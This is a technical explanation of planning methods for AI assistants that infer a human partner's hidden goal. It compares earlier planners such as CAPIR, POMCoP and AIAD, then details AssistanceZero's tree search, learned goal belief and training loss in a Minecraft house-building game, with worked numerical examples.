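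The dog keeps an exact belief about which ghost the player is after. Its human model assumes that the player usually picks moves that work well with the dog's best reply, and in the example that Nguyen and colleagues give, it allows a 20 per cent chance of switching ghosts at each step. After every move, Bayes' rule updates the belief. The dog then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

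$$\sum_i b(i)\,Q_i(s_i,a),$$

where $b(i)$ is the belief that the player is after ghost $i$, $s_i$ is the part of the game that concerns that ghost, and $Q_i$ is the reward to expect if both players know from then on that ghost $i$ is the target. The formula takes account of uncertainty about the present move but assumes that it will vanish straight afterwards. Planners call this rule QMDP. In the example of the three houses, it would value waiting at 0.76. A question that revealed the right house would truly be worth 0.76, but the rule would see no advantage in asking it, since it expects to learn the answer anyway.

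Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with a member of the research team controlling it, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated CAPIR better than or indistinguishable from the human helper more than half the time. CAPIR did worse on the fourth, where one route through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts. It took several turns to identify the target, longer than the human helper took. On the fifth and largest level, pairs with CAPIR took only 4.3 per cent longer than pairs with the human helper.

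Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *POMCoP* (2012), combined POMCP with a model of the human player to plan a sidekick's actions. The planner represents its uncertainty about the player's intentions and can choose actions that reveal those intentions or keep several options open. Macindoe (2013), in *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, gives a fuller set of experiments. The main one uses Cops and Robbers, a chase through a maze with one-way doors, in which the sidekick has to help catch the robber the human has in mind. The planner ran 50,000 simulations before each move. It could ask which robber the human was after, or wait and infer it from the human's movements.

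Macindoe compared the POMCP sidekick with a planner that used CAPIR's rule, in 100 games with a simulated human on each of five maps. It needed the fewest moves overall, and on four of the maps it asked its question within its first four moves. When it could not ask, it did only slightly worse on most maps, although on one it sometimes gambled on a door too early and ended up on the wrong side.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching, because POMCP's human model moved in almost the same way as the simulated human, while the CAPIR-like planner used a less accurate model. Macindoe also ran POMCP without questions and with a human model similar to the CAPIR-like planner's. The two planners then behaved alike on most maps, but POMCP did very badly on one. Its model assumed a cooperative partner who would stand still until the sidekick had driven a robber closer, but the simulated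 human walked towards its target. POMCP wrongly inferred that the human was chasing the blue robber, went through a one-way door, and got stuck. These results suggest that much of POMCP's advantage on these maps came from its better human model.

The two planners performed about equally well in Collaborative Ghostbuster. Macindoe attributes this to mistakes doing little harm there, because a dog that herds the wrong ghost can turn round, unlike a sidekick stuck behind a one-way door. The building game is more like Collaborative Ghostbuster in this respect, since either player can break a misplaced block.

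Search was also slow. POMCP took 1.4 seconds per move in Cops and Robbers at its fastest, and about 13 seconds on one ghost map. On the larger of two extra mazes, Macindoe raised the number of simulations to 100,000, which took 31 seconds per move. The sidekick still never caught the furthest robber, which was at least 72 steps away, because the search tree wasn't deep enough to find a plan that long.

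### Planning for a person who adapts

The planners so far treat the human's behaviour as fixed. In the cooking games of Malik and colleagues, the human chooses ingredients with the robot's future response in mind. Their shortcut spares the planner the coordinator's long list of rules for the human. It starts from the last step and works backwards. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of an action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. By the time the planner considers $\sigma$, it has already calculated the value $\alpha$ of every follow-up plan. It can therefore work out how good each action is for a human who knows the recipe:

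$$Q_H(a^H)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')\bigr].$$

The average is over the next states $s'$ that can follow when the human takes $a^H$ and the robot takes $a^R$ in the present state $s$, which includes the recipe. The value of the robot's plan is then

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid Q_H)\,Q_H(a^H).$$

The human policy $\pi_H$ can always choose the best action, or it can make mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. In both cases, the planner needs to search only over the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this still finds the best plan when the human is perfectly rational.

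With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 394.5 seconds and the modified one took 0.111 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The number of ingredients was a greater obstacle than the number of recipes. With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

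They also tried POMCP, with two recipes and 30,000 simulations. It did poorly with more than four ingredients because each action included a rule for the human, which gave the tree too many branches. A version of POMCP with the same shortcut solved games with six and seven ingredients. To predict what the human would do, it stored separate value estimates for each recipe at every node it visited. That is practical for a few recipes but not for a collection of houses too large to list.

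In the solutions, the human signalled their goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had predicted. A human who wanted soup started with tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a step. In a test with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the simulated human signalled. When the human acted as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the human was rational and about 40 per cent if the human made mistakes.

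The robot's assumptions about the human mattered less. Averaged over the four kinds of human, a robot that expected a rational human to signal succeeded in 77 per cent of games, and one that expected a rational human to act as if alone succeeded in 76 per cent. In this small game, an assistant lost little by planning for a human who doesn't signal. AssistanceZero also treats its human model as one that doesn't signal.

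Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with both kinds of robot. The robot that expected teaching had a clear advantage only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Ten of the twelve preferred it. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", and this may have influenced their behaviour and ratings.

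### Advising a user with unknown biases

All these planners assume a known model of how the user makes decisions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) drops part of this assumption. Its method, AI-advised decision-making (AIAD), recommends actions to a user, who can reject them. The assistant is given neither the user's reward function nor the biases that might lead the user to reject good advice. The original BAMCP assumes a known reward, but AIAD plans with a variant that samples both the reward function and the biases at the root of each simulation.

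One test was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. Simulated users had different interests and tolerances for admission prices, and about half refused to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, users with an AIAD adviser made better plans after 18 or more actions than users with any of the alternatives, which learned the user's preferences and then made some or all of the decisions themselves. A combined version, which could advise and change the plan directly, was ahead from the eighth action.

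In the other test, the user decided how much of three products to make each day. Users earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A program that watched the user for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6. Even a program that knew the true reward function earned only 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the benefit to the user's ability to ignore bad advice. An assistant that places blocks has less of this protection, because the person has to notice a misplaced block and spend a step breaking it. The simulated users followed the same decision model that the planner used, with only its settings hidden, so the tests don't show what would happen with a real person who decides differently.

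The day-trip test also showed a weakness in the sampled belief, whose particles couldn't cover all possible combinations of interests. Late in the episode, every method's estimate of the user's reward had little uncertainty but was far from the truth.

### Why sampled houses run out

All of the assistance planners had much less to infer than a program that must identify a house. CAPIR had to distinguish three ghosts, the sidekick a few robbers, and the cooking robot at most six recipes. AIAD allowed a continuous range of preferences but described them with a few numbers for the products and roughly twenty for the day trip. Researchers wrote every human model by hand, as a formula or a set of rules, rather than training it on recordings of people. Each planner represented its belief either exactly, with a probability for every goal, or with a set of samples.

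An exact belief over $10^{400}$ houses would need more numbers than any computer could store. A sampled belief needs far fewer, but it soon runs out of houses that fit what the person has built. If each block the person places ruled out half of the remaining houses, fewer than one of 50,000 sampled houses would be left, on average, after 16 blocks. Doubling the sample would make it last one more block, and a billion houses would last for about 30, while a house in the building game can fill up to 576 cells.

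Real evidence is less clear-cut, because people make mistakes and a sensible human model rarely gives an action zero probability. The weight would concentrate on the few sampled houses that happen to fit best. The assistant would then be overconfident about the rest of the building, much as the estimates were in the day-trip test.

Running more simulations doesn't replace the lost candidate houses, because the person's goal stays the same throughout an episode, and a simulation that starts with one house ends with the same house. In the Pac-Man game, ghosts move at random, so simulations keep producing new hidden states. New candidate houses have to come from another source. In Battleship, a few rules for moving ships were enough to produce new candidates. Comparable rules for houses would have to change walls, roofs and windows together, so that the result still looked like something a person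 would build and fitted everything the person had done.

MBAG's test houses are separate from its training houses. A planner that used the training houses as its candidate goals would have a realistic set small enough to store, but none would exactly match the test house, so the planner would drift towards whichever was most similar.

The tree also needs many more simulations when the person has many likely actions. In the example of the three houses, 480 simulations reached the same node, enough to average over the houses that remained possible. But if the person has 20 likely actions at each step, 100 simulations leave about five for each action after one step and fewer than one for each pair of actions after two. That is too few to work out what the assistant should do with the evidence it would have by then.

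An assistant doesn't need to consider complete houses if it can estimate the probability of each block type in each cell. A half-built row of stone is strong evidence about the next cell in the row, even if thousands of different roofs could go on top. AssistanceZero takes this approach, using a trained network to predict rewards and the person's next action from the history.

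## How AssistanceZero chooses an action

AssistanceZero chooses each action with a tree search much like AlphaZero's, in which a neural network supplies the rewards and the person's simulated moves. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 100 simulations per decision during training and 20 in their tests, which is about as many as a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can run while Minecraft is played in real time. Silver and Veness report that POMCP, which doesn't use a neural network, could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. Each of AssistanceZero's simulations therefore has to contribute much more to the choice of action.

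### What the network predicts

The network receives the world as a grid of 1,100 cells. For each cell, the input records the current block, any player standing there, and the player who last placed or broke a block there. It also includes the players' inventories and the time. Six convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring cells, so a half-built wall can affect the prediction for the cell at its end. Each layer combines information from a region of 5 × 5 × 5 cells, and six in a row are enough to carry information across the whole grid. Two further LSTM layers keep a memory for every cell from one step to the next. In practice, the network receives the history $h$ as the current grid plus this memory.

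The network has four heads:

- The policy head, $\pi^\phi(a^R\mid h)$, gives each assistant action a probability before any search. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.
- The value head, $\hat V^\phi(h)$, estimates the discounted reward that the pair will still collect.
- The goal head, $\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h)$, gives the probability of each of the ten block types in each cell of the finished house. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the reward parameter prediction head.
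- The human-action head, $\hat p^\phi(a^H\mid h)$, gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The goal head's output is the assistant's goal belief. It consists of 11,000 probabilities, ten for each cell.

The policy head produces 28 numbers per cell: ten for placing each type of block, ten for handing a block over, one for breaking, and seven for waiting and moving. Waiting and moving don't depend on the cell, so the network adds up their probabilities across the grid. It then sets the probability of every impossible action to zero and rescales the rest. The human-action head works the same way.

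### Picking an action to try

Each node in the search tree represents a history, as in POMCP, and each branch is a pair of simultaneous actions, one by each player. A simulation starts at the present history. At each node it reaches, the search picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R)+c\,\pi^\phi(a^R\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}.$$

This is AlphaZero's selection formula, known as PUCT, with the history in place of the state and the exploration weight $c$ set to 1. As before, $Q$ is an action's average result and $N$ is its number of visits.

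The results of simulations in the building game can be negative or well above 1, so raw averages could outweigh the exploration term. The search therefore rescales them at each node so that the lowest result seen there becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Laidlaw and colleagues took this step from MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant is next to an empty corner cell and has only three possible actions. After four simulations, the two that began with waiting have returned 1.8 and 2.2, the one that began with placing stone in the corner has returned 2.5, and the one that began with moving up has returned 1.5:

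| Action | Policy head | Visits | Average result | Rescaled average | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Place stone | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Move up | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Placing stone has the highest total, so the fifth simulation begins with it.

The real game has far more actions than simulations, so the search never tries most of them. POMCP's formula divides by the visit count alone, which means POMCP must try every action once before repeating any. If AssistanceZero did that, its 20 simulations would run out before it looked beyond the first step. AssistanceZero's formula has $1+N$ in the denominator, so the search can skip actions to which the policy head gives a low probability. It sets $Q$ for an untried action to the average of all results at that node, which would be 2.0 in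 the example, or 0.5 after rescaling. It tries such an action if the policy head gives it a high probability or if the actions already tried do worse than average.

Placing and breaking cause another difficulty because each has so many versions. Suppose the policy head gives placing a total probability of 0.4, spread evenly over 400 combinations of location and block, and gives moving left 0.1. If the search has visited the node four times without trying any of these actions, the exploration term is 0.2 for moving left but only 0.002 for each placement. The exploration term would strongly favor moving left, even though the policy head gave placing a block four times the probability.

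Laidlaw and colleagues found it helpful to split the choice into two stages. The search first picks a type of action, such as placing, breaking or moving up, using the combined probabilities, scores and visit counts of each type's actions. In the example with 400 placements, this raises the exploration term for placing to 0.8. If the search picks placing or breaking, it then selects among the actions of that type in the same way to choose the location and, for placing, the block. In the corner example, each type has only one action, so the two stages make no difference.

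During training, the search also adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes explores actions to which the network gives low probability. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues set the noise parameter to 0.25 for the type of action and to 10 divided by the number of valid actions for the second stage. If these settings work as they do in AlphaZero, the second-stage noise falls mostly on a few actions when there are many to choose from. This can raise the probability of one of several hundred possible placements enough for the search to try it, whereas evenly spread noise would hardly change the probability of any placement.

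### Simulating the person's move

After picking an action for the assistant, the search samples one for the person from the human-action head's probabilities. Suppose the head assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person extending a row of stone towards the corner and 0.4 to them walking away, and the fifth simulation samples extending the row. The search then computes the new arrangement of blocks from the game's rules, so the network doesn't have to learn what happens when someone places a block.

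The human-action head has no access to the goal, so its prediction has to cover every house that the person might still have in mind. A perfect head would give

$$p(a^H\mid h)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid h)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta),$$

which is the human model's behaviour averaged over the goal belief. The network learns to predict this average directly, without listing the houses.

AssistanceZero also differs from MuZero in that it draws the person's move at random. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that MuZero assumes the full state is visible to the program and each action leads to exactly one next state. In the building game, the same action by the assistant can lead to many next states, depending on what the person does.

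### Scoring a block without listing the houses

The search now needs the reward for the two simulated moves. Let $h'$ be the history after both. The expected reward is an average over all possible goals:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h').$$

This sum has about $10^{400}$ terms, but the search can group them. Placing a block changes only one cell, and the reward depends only on what the finished house has in that cell. For example, every house with stone in the corner gives the same reward for placing stone there. The search can therefore use the total probability of these houses, which is the probability the goal head predicts for stone in that cell.

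Let $p$ be that figure. Placing stone in the empty corner earns +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

In the example, the goal head gives a probability of 0.7 that the finished house has stone in the corner and 0.3 that it has air. Placing stone there is therefore worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Breaking a stone block already in a cell is worth $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the finished house has stone in that cell. Waiting or moving is worth nothing in itself.

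This shortcut is exact for any given belief, even if the cells depend on each other. A window on the left may make a window on the right almost certain, but the average reward for placing glass on the left still depends only on the probability of glass on the left.

The inconsistency in the published reward matters here. Suppose the corner had a probability of 0.7 for stone, 0.2 for wood and 0.1 for air. If placing the wrong type of block loses a point, as the definition implies, placing stone is worth 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.4. If it earns 0, as in the appendix on training, placing stone is worth 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. Training under the second rule would therefore give an assistant more incentive to place a block when a cell should clearly be solid but its material is uncertain.

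### A separate belief for each player's move

The formula for the expected reward uses the belief after both moves, but Laidlaw and colleagues describe a less noisy alternative. The reward in the building game is the sum of a part that depends on the person's action, $R^H$, and a part that depends on the assistant's, $R^R$, except perhaps when both players work on the same cell at once. The alternative scores the person's part with the belief after the simulated moves and the assistant's part with the belief before them:

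$$\hat R=\sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h')+\sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h).$$

The search needs the later belief to estimate the person's part of the reward because the person can see the blueprint. Suppose the goal head gives a probability of 0.75 for stone in the next cell of the row. A player who placed stone there without seeing the blueprint could expect to earn 0.5. But if the person places it, it probably belongs there, so the probability might rise to 0.95 and the expected reward to 0.9. The search would underestimate how useful the person's work is if it used the earlier belief.

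The assistant's part can use the earlier belief, because its own moves carry no evidence about the goal. Suppose the probability of stone in the corner rises to 0.9 if the person extends the row and falls to 0.4 if they walk away. Using the later belief, the search would score the assistant's block at 0.8 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.4, which is exactly what the earlier belief gives in one step. In general,

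$$\sum_{a^H}p(a^H\mid h)\,p(\theta\mid h,a^H,a^R)=p(\theta\mid h,a^R)=p(\theta\mid h).$$

The first equality holds because the two players act at the same time, and averaging over the person's possible actions cancels out the effect of seeing any one of them. The second holds because the assistant's own move adds no information about the goal.

Both methods therefore give the same score on average, but using the later belief makes each score either 0.8 or −0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. This much noise matters because the search may try an action only once or twice. If the first simulated person walked away, a good block could look like a mistake, and the search might not try it again.

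In the fifth simulation, the person extends the row. The assistant's block is worth 0.4 and the person's is worth 0.9, so the reward for the step is 1.3.

### Extending the tree and making the choice

When a simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it as a new node and runs the network on it once. This gives the search everything it will need at that node later: probabilities for both players' actions, a new belief about the goal, and an estimate of the reward still to come. POMCP would get that estimate by playing random moves from the new node, but AssistanceZero takes it from the network's value head and ends the simulation there.

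The search then passes the result back up the path. Each node on the way receives the discounted sum of the rewards below it, plus the discounted estimate from the new node. If the value head gives 1.0 in the example, the fifth simulation returns

$$1.3+0.95\times1.0=2.25.$$

The average for placing stone falls from 2.5 to 2.375, or 0.875 after rescaling. With the new visit counts, placing stone has a total of 1.10, waiting has 0.87 and moving up has 0.22, so the sixth simulation also begins by placing stone. If the simulated person extends the row again, the simulation reaches the node added by the fifth simulation and uses that node's beliefs and predictions to go one step further. If the person walks away, the simulation creates a different node.

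After the last simulation, the search turns the visit counts into a policy:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{MCTS}}(a^R\mid h)\propto N(h,a^R)^{\tau}.$$

The exponent $\tau$ is 1.5 in the building game, which gives frequently tried actions a higher probability than their share of the simulations. If 13 of 20 simulations began by placing stone, 5 by waiting and 2 by moving up, the exponent would change their shares of 65, 25 and 10 per cent to probabilities of about 77, 18 and 5 per cent. During training, these probabilities are also the target for the policy head.

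The test settings given on PyPI for the released software turn off the random noise and turn on an option called "argmax_tree_policy", which, judging by its name, makes the assistant take the most probable action instead of sampling one. For computers without a graphics card, the instructions suggest a single simulation per decision. The program then samples the assistant's action directly from the policy head, so the assistant effectively plays without search.

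### A new belief at every node

AssistanceZero recomputes its goal belief at every new node, a computation that BAMCP avoids by root sampling. Guez and colleagues called the method that recomputes the belief BA-UCT, and proved that it and BAMCP produce the same simulated histories with the same probabilities. Their proof works down the tree one step at a time. If the samples at one node match the belief that Bayes' rule would give there, the sorting shown in the three-houses example makes them match at the next node too.

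AssistanceZero's tree has the same form as BA-UCT's, but one pass of the network replaces the Bayesian calculation. A pass takes the same amount of computation however many houses are possible. Silver and Veness considered searching directly over histories when they designed POMCP. They noted that this needs a simulator that can generate the next history from the present one, which is usually slower and harder to write than one that starts from a complete state. AssistanceZero learns the difficult parts of such a simulator from experience, using its human-action and goal heads.

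The main advantage is that each node has a complete belief from its first visit. Root sampling has to build up a node's belief from the simulations that pass through it. The earlier three-house example used 480 simulations at one node, and AssistanceZero has at most 100 for the whole tree. AssistanceZero also can't run out of candidate houses, because it never samples any.

With perfect predictions, a simulated person can behave sensibly over several steps without having a definite house in mind. Suppose the search draws the person's first move from $p(a^H_1\mid h)$ and the second from a prediction that takes the first into account. By the rules of probability, each pair of moves comes up exactly as often as it would if the search had picked a house at the start and simulated a person building it. For example, a simulated person who starts on a low roof would go on to finish a low roof, because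 the first move would change the prediction for the second.

### Where the predictions can go wrong

The trained network is imperfect, and the search does not force its predictions to be consistent with each other. If the network gives too little weight to a simulated person's first move, that person can begin with a low roof and continue with a high one. Root sampling prevents this because it fixes one house for each simulated person.

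The goal head also predicts each cell separately. Suppose a row of ten cells will be either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The correct output is 0.5 for stone and 0.5 for wood in every cell, but these probabilities don't capture the fact that the cells must match. Drawing each cell separately from them would produce a matching row only once in 512 attempts. AssistanceZero avoids this problem because it never fills in a house from the goal head. The connection between the cells has to come from how the network responds to new events. For example, if a simulated person places stone in the first cell, the next pass of the network can raise the probability of stone in the other nine.

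Laidlaw and colleagues compare the learned goal belief to an earlier method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained a network to predict a player's hidden hand from the history of the game. The network predicts one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest, and each prediction takes the earlier cards into account:

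$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid h)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(c_i\mid h,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

Predicting the cards one after another lets the program sample complete hands in which the cards fit together. It needs complete hands because it tests each possible move by playing the game forward from them. It discards any hand that contradicts what the player has seen. In two-player Hanabi, the method kept 55 per cent of the improvement from exact search with about 36 times less computation, and 91 per cent with about 5 times less. Predicting a house in the same way would take one prediction per cell, or 1,100 in a row. AssistanceZero makes all of these predictions in a single pass, but as a result it cannot sample a coherent house.

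A learned belief can also violate Bayes' rule. In the corner example, the probability of stone was 0.7 before the person's move and 0.9 or 0.4 after it. These figures are consistent with Bayes' rule because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the network instead gave 0.5 after the person walked away, the average would be 0.74, so the search's average belief would shift towards stone before any evidence arrived. The two ways of scoring the assistant's block would also disagree, with the earlier belief giving 0.40 and the later one 0.48 on average.

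The assistant's own actions are another possible source of error. In exact inference, they give no evidence about the person's goal. But the network's input records who placed each block, and if most of the assistant's blocks during training were correct, the network could learn to treat a block the assistant placed as evidence that it belongs there. A simulated block might then raise the belief in the guess that led the search to place it. The less noisy reward estimate keeps this error out of the block's own score because it uses the belief from before the move, but the error can still affect beliefs and value estimates further down the tree.

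Finally, the belief depends on the partner the network trained with. Hu and colleagues stress that their network's predictions are accurate only while the other player follows the policy it had during training. When both players used the search, each changed the behaviour that the other's belief relied on, and their results got worse. The same limit applies to AssistanceZero with a real person. If someone breaks blocks to get a better view, the network will form its belief as if the human model had broken them, and the search will plan from that belief.

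### How waiting can be worth more than acting

As in the example of the three houses, the search can prefer waiting because the person's next move brings evidence. Take the corner again, with the same limits: two steps left, one block to place and no breaking. Placing stone now is worth 0.40. If the assistant waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that the person extends the row. The probability of stone then rises to 0.9, and placing it is worth 0.8. If the person walks away, the probability falls to 0.4 and the assistant leaves the corner empty. Waiting is therefore worth

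$$0.95\times0.6\times0.8\approx0.46,$$

and the assistant does better to wait.

The result depends on updating the belief inside the tree. If the search kept the present belief of 0.7 throughout, it would value waiting at only 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, and the assistant would place the stone at once. CAPIR's rule assumes the goal will be known after the next step, so it overvalues waiting, at 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.67. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same shortcut in their game with two Tetris shapes because they regard full planning over beliefs as too slow while the robot is working. The shortcut is exact under their conditions but not in the building game.

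The building game does allow players to break blocks, so the assistant can place stone immediately and break it again if the person walks away. Breaking it would then be worth 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2, so placing stone immediately is worth 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.48, slightly more than the 0.46 from waiting. In this two-step problem, placing a block that is more likely right than wrong always beats waiting, by $(1-\gamma)(2p-1)$, as long as the assistant has nothing better to do on either step. Under the published reward, the assistant has good reason to hold back mainly when no block is more likely right than wrong, or when its time is better spent on a block elsewhere that is more likely to be right.

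An action can also be worth taking because the person's response gives the assistant information about the goal. If the assistant adds a block to a wall that may already be high enough, the human-action head can predict how likely the person is to break it. In the branch where the person breaks it, the goal head can lower the expected height of the whole wall, which makes the assistant's later blocks more likely to be correct. The search includes those later gains in the value of the first block. But the tree has to cover at least three steps to show this directly: the assistant's block, the person's response, and an assistant action that uses the new information. With 20 simulations and many likely human actions, few branches go that deep. Where they stop short, the value head has to account for the later gains by giving higher estimates to histories with clearer evidence about the house.

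Guez and colleagues give an example of how small the value of information can be. A player chooses repeatedly between a sure payment of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability. The player's belief about that probability is the same as if they had first thought every value equally likely and then seen 16 wins and 18 losses, so they expect the gamble to pay only 0.47 per try on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best choice is still to gamble, because a run of wins would show that it is worth continuing. But the advantage is tiny, since starting with the gamble is worth 10.088 in total and starting with the sure payment is worth 10.084. Guez and colleagues found that BAMCP was slow to find the best choice in such close cases. A search with 20 simulations has little chance of detecting a difference that small, so in AssistanceZero any such preference would have to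 come from what the network has already learned.

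## How the network is trained, and with which simulated partner

The network learns by playing the building game with a simulated person who can see the blueprint. At first its predictions are close to random, and the search that relies on them chooses poor actions. The simulated person keeps building anyway, so even the earliest games contain examples of how a house is built and what the person does next. Once the predictions improve, the search can choose better actions for the assistant.

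### The training cycle

Laidlaw and colleagues ran 256 games in parallel. In each training iteration, the assistant plays 64 steps in every game, with 100 simulations per step, and then all the games pause wherever they are. This produces 256 × 64, or 16,384, steps. The program keeps each 64-step stretch, called a fragment, whole because the network's LSTM layers have to process the steps in order.

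The fragments go into a replay buffer, a store of recent play that holds 262,144 steps, or sixteen iterations' worth. The program draws 65,536 steps from the buffer, adjusts the network's weights to fit them better, and resumes the games with the new weights. The network trains on each step about four times, on average, before newer play replaces it.

Training lasts 500 iterations, or about 8.2 million steps and 819 million simulations. A game has at most 1,500 steps, so this equals roughly 5,500 full-length games. The PyPI instructions refer to a released assistant with the number 2000 in its file name. It may come from a longer run, or the software may count iterations differently.

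The simulated person starts each game in a random place. The first game in each of the 256 worlds also has a random length. Otherwise all the games would reach the same stage at the same time, and the network would train only on foundations in one iteration and only on roofs in another.

### The five-part loss

Training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. For a fragment of $n$ steps, the loss is

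$$\begin{aligned}L(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[\;&\lambda_{\text{policy}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{\mathrm{MCTS}}_t\,\|\,\pi^\phi(\cdot\mid h_t)\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{value}}\bigl(\hat V^\phi(h_t)-G_t\bigr)^2\\&-\lambda_{\text{goal}}\log\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)+\lambda_{\text{prev}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t(\theta)\bigr)\\&-\lambda_{\text{action}}\log\hat p^\phi(a^H_t\mid h_t)\Bigr].\end{aligned}$$

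Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one term.

The first term, with a weight of 1, trains the policy head to match the search, as in AlphaZero.

The second term trains the value head to predict $G_t$, the discounted reward that the pair later collected. The published formula sums rewards to the end of the game, but a fragment usually stops long before then, so the program must fill in the rest, most likely with the value head's estimate. This term has a weight of only 0.01. A pair that places one correct block per step has a discounted return of up to 20, so squared errors can reach the hundreds and could otherwise outweigh the other terms.

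The third term, with a weight of 3, trains the goal head on the true house. For each cell, it adds a penalty that is smaller when the head gave the correct block a higher probability. Suppose the network receives the same input in many situations, and the corner is stone in 70 per cent of them. An output of 0.7 for stone gives an average penalty of 0.61, while 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.9 gives 0.76. The true frequency always gives the lowest average penalty, so the head learns to estimate the probabilities Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule.

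The last term does the same for the human-action head, with a weight of 1. Its label is the action the simulated person took at that step.

### Why the goal head needs a brake

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, possibly because the buffer is small. It holds 1,024 steps from each of the 256 games, which is less than one full-length game, so the training data may come from only a few hundred houses at a time. The network can lower its loss by memorizing those houses, but that doesn't help it predict new ones.

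The fourth term in the loss counteracts this. When the assistant plays a step, the program saves the goal head's prediction, $\hat p_t(\theta)$. When the network later trains on that step, the term penalizes predictions far from the saved one. The term's weight rises steadily from 0 to 30 during training, so the head can learn quickly at first.

If the saved prediction gave stone a probability of 0.70 in a cell where the house does have stone, repeated training on this one example without the penalty would push the probability towards 1. With the penalty weighted at 30 and the goal term at 3, the probability settles at about 0.73. The head can still learn a general pattern, because each new round of play saves new predictions, and evidence from many houses can move them a little further each time. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant without the penalty, and it was less helpful.

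### Labels and the starting belief

Training the goal head requires the finished house as a label for every game. The training program has this label because it picked the house itself. With a real person, the assistant has no such label while it is helping, so it can update its belief about the goal but can't train the goal head in the same way. Using the method for another task would require a large collection of realistic goals before training began.

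The collection also sets the assistant's prior, its belief before the person has done anything. If most training houses have a wooden floor, the goal head will predict one in an empty world. All the goals come from the CraftAssist houses, so the assistant would initially predict a house even if someone wanted to build a bridge. Exact Bayesian inference could correct this as evidence came in, provided the prior gave bridges some probability, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to do so far from its training data. The separate test houses don't show how serious the problem is, because they come from the same collection.

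Bayes' rule combines the prior with an estimate of how a person with a given goal would behave. The network learns this estimate from its simulated partner.

### Related algorithms

Learned belief search, the Hanabi method described earlier, trains its belief network in much the same way as AssistanceZero. Hu and colleagues filled a replay buffer with games and trained the network to predict the hidden cards, with the real cards as labels. They trained the playing policy first and kept it fixed, whereas AssistanceZero trains its policy and belief together. Hu and colleagues noticed that search could lead into situations that were rare in the belief network's training data. When their program played its simulated games to the end, the belief failed completely in 0.1 per cent of games, against 0.0083 per cent when it stopped each simulation early. They suggested retraining the belief on games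 played with search, which is how AssistanceZero plays all its training games.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero's learned model predicts only what matters for planning, so its internal version of the rules can differ from the real one. AssistanceZero uses the real rules for blocks and movement and learns only about the person and the goal.

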